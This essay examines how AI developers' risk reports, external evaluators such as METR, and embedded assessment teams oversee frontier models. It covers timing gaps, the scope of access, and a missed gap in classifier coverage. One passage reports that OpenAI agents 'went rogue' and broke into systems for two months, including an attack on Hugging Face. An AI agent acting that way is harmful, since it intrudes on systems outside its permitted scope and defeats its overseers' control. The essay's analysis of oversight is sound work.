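In the first of these reports, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few participants, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer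 as a "no".

METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic's reasoning considered whether a model could fully automate research but overlooked the chance that AI might speed research up dramatically well before that. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field.

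This review was useful, but by the time it came out on May 8, Anthropic's partners had been using the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview for a month.

Anthropic published its second report on August 14. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, puts it at 186 pages. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters against dangerous use) that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic launches several models in eleven months, so the gap is a strong example of a fault that can go unnoticed through successive release tests because it lies in a system that many models share.

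Risk Reports also take time to write. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers the situation on July 15, so its information was a month old when it appeared. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went deeper, because METR had the private version of the report and data from its long exercise. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

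The private version contained more doubt than the public one. In public, Anthropic acknowledged that its research had sped up a lot, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. Using the company's figures, METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but readers would probably have imagined a lower number. They did not get the estimate until an outsider supplied it on November 5, 113 days after the date the report covers.

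### Evaluators who work inside the company

A team that stays inside a company does not have to wait for the next assessment. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has gone further toward keeping this promise. By October 15, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. According to UA.News'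 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

The comparison with bank inspections is too generous, because Anthropic invited METR in, while a bank cannot choose its inspectors. Experts told Reuters that they were concerned about independence for this reason. METR takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access and free computing. Its *Updates* page records funding commitments from other sources of about $71 million over six months. But Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

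OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. thezvi notes that the assessors have no access to Slack, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the projects checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publicly share its results on models used only internally, the models a release test is most likely to miss.

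OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face investigation shows why an assessment's scope matters. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, but OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR still produced 91 pages of alarming detail. A permanent team with wider access might have noticed something before the attack.

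On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI has presented its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, a claim thezvi considers plausible. But an auditor would normally check whether a company keeps its own rules, and OpenAI has not given any of its four assessors that job.

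Auditors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra is right that an auditor's approval would mean little for now. An auditor could still check simpler facts, such as whether monitoring was switched on, who had access to a model and when staff first used it.

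### A model that arrives between two reports

When a company assesses its models on a schedule, a new model can come into use months before the next report, as Claude Mythos Preview did. Anthropic's staff began using it on February 24, 2026. The company's first Risk Report, published that month, had assessed the risk of automated research for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Partners got Mythos Preview on April 7, and the second report came out on August 14. If Anthropic had published only on schedule, outsiders would have waited for its analysis until 171 days after internal use began and 129 days after the launch. They learned about the model much earlier because Anthropic published a system card with the launch.

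METR's four-week window happened to include the first 20 days of that internal use. But if staff had started on March 17, a day after the window closed, they could still have used the model for 42 days and given it to partners on April 28, three weeks before METR published anything.

Suppose assessors visit for 28 days every six months (182 days), and a model like this is in internal use for 42 days starting at a random time. The chance that the two periods overlap is (28 + 42)/182, or about 38%, so assessors would miss more than three in five such models. With a visit every three months, the chance rises to 77%. To guarantee an overlap, visits would have to start no more than 70 days apart. METR's second exercise took 78 days, so at that interval the next visit would begin before it ended.

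Assessors who arrive after a model is in use can still study records of what it did. They may find a recurring flaw in the company's monitoring, but too late to prevent any harm it has allowed. An embedded team would already be at the company when a new model was ready, but it would still need the right to examine the model and time to test it.

Even with such a team, somebody has to test the version that customers are about to get, with its final safeguards in place, and has to test it for misuse, which METR's pilot did not cover. At launch, the company also has a definite decision to make, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas a report in August comes too late to stop a release in June. METR uses both methods. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's June release, between METR's two exercises, and published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, during the second.

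A developer could save work by dividing topics between the company-wide report and the release test. The report would cover monitoring, security, staff access and the pace of progress, which many models share, and the test would cover what is particular to the new version. The test would also check the latest report's assumptions. If the new model was more capable than the report assumed, or had permissions the report did not cover, the developer would have to revise the report before launch. Anthropic would have had plenty of occasions to do this, since its August report describes the situation as of July 15 and it launched six models between then and November 9.
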